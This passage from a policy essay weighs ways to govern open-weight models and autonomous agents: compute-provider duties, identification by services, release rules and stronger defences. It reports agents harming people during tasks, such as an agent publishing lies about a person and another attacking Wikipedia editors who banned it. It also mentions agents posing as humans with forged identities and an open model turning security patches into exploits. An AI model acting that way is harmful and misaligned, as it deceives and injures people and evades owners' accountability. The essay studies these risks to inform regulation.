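AISI's figure had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. The true gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that the companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

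GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If AISI's range holds, an open model could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. But the delay is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or replace a hospital's old computers. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year.

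### Duties on compute providers

One proposal is to put duties on the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies could look for very large deployments and ask the customer for proof that its agents have identifiers, monitoring or logs. The best argument for this is that thousands of agents can do far more damage than one, and they use enough computing power for the cloud company to notice. Most businesses also rent their computing power, because cloud companies can usually run machines more cheaply.

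This would miss small deployments such as MJ Rathbun, a single agent, and agents on people's own computers. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, is an open model with 30 billion parameters that Meta and Apple optimised for a desktop Mac, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Privacy is the main objection. A compute provider may not be able to tell a purchasing agent from other software without inspecting the customer's activity. Since a handful of companies dominate the market, Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A hospital that ran its own model on rented machines to protect patients' data would lose much of that protection.

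A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Compute providers could verify the identity of customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, keep an emergency contact for each, and stop a machine when lawfully ordered to. They could do this without reading customers' data. These measures would help in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face if the agents were running on rented machines and nobody knew whose agents they were.

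### Identification required by services

An agent on a home computer still needs other people's websites to buy gloves or publish an article. The people who run those websites can therefore demand identification before they serve it, whoever made the model and wherever it runs. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls for laws on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding their operators liable, which platforms would have a duty to enforce.

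A service can ban an agent from its own site but can't stop it from acting elsewhere. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's editors after they caught it contributing and banned it. Agents can also pass as people, and Chan and colleagues expect some to use forged or stolen identity documents. But they think many users will still choose interfaces built for agents because these are more convenient, and services can require an identifier on those interfaces.

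This approach could also concentrate power. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few approved companies, people would have to use those agents even if the companies kept excessive logs or did not support the user's language. The hospital could no longer use its own agent, even if it ran the agent carefully. Independent owners therefore need a cheap way to get an identifier that services accept. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting the requirement to risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and to business users above a certain size.

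They offer a milder alternative, in which services may admit unidentified agents but courts consider the missing identifier when deciding the owner's liability. This would give the hospital a reason to identify its agent, but it would do little about an owner nobody can find, such as the owner of MJ Rathbun.

A site like GitHub could reasonably keep a verified contact for every account that an agent runs, as a vehicle registry does for every number plate. Some owners would evade such a rule by disguising their agents as people, but it would have applied to MJ Rathbun, which openly presented itself as an agent.

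### Rules at the release of weights

The case for regulating the release of weights is that developers cannot keep control of a model afterwards. AISI describes the risk of misuse after release as "persistent and irreversible". A regulator could require tests before release and prohibit developers from releasing the weights of the most dangerous models. The tests should include a version of the model with its refusals removed, since some users will remove them.

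In the EU, open models lose their exemption from some documentation duties if they pose a systemic risk. The White House's voluntary framework does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a serious omission, because a developer who finds a fault after release can correct or withdraw a closed model, but not the copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

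But a national rule has limited reach. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. If the US government stopped American companies from releasing weights, a hospital that wanted to run its own model would probably choose a Chinese one. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

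The US First Amendment may be another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A strict licensing system would also leave the best models with a few companies that could raise prices or cut customers off.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposes a trade that addresses this concern. AI companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that few models may be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The proposal is still better than a general ban, as long as the evaluators can refuse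 a release even when the schedule calls for one.

### Stronger defences

Others would accept that some agents will run without a provider and focus on protecting the targets those agents might attack. This works against agents from any country and doesn't require watching anyone's computer or limiting who may publish a model. Open models can help, as when Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

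A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Recent evidence supports the critic. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that takes a month to install updates would be exposed even longer. Until it can update faster, it should at least disconnect from the internet any systems that don't need it and limit what any single account can do.

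Hospitals need these defences whatever lawmakers decide about open models, but the defences do not help with every harm. Shambaugh had already removed his personal information from data brokers, recognised his attacker as an agent and had time to publish a reply. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared. No software update can stop an agent from publishing lies about someone on another website, so the target needs a quick way to have the lies removed and a legal way to find the agent's owner.
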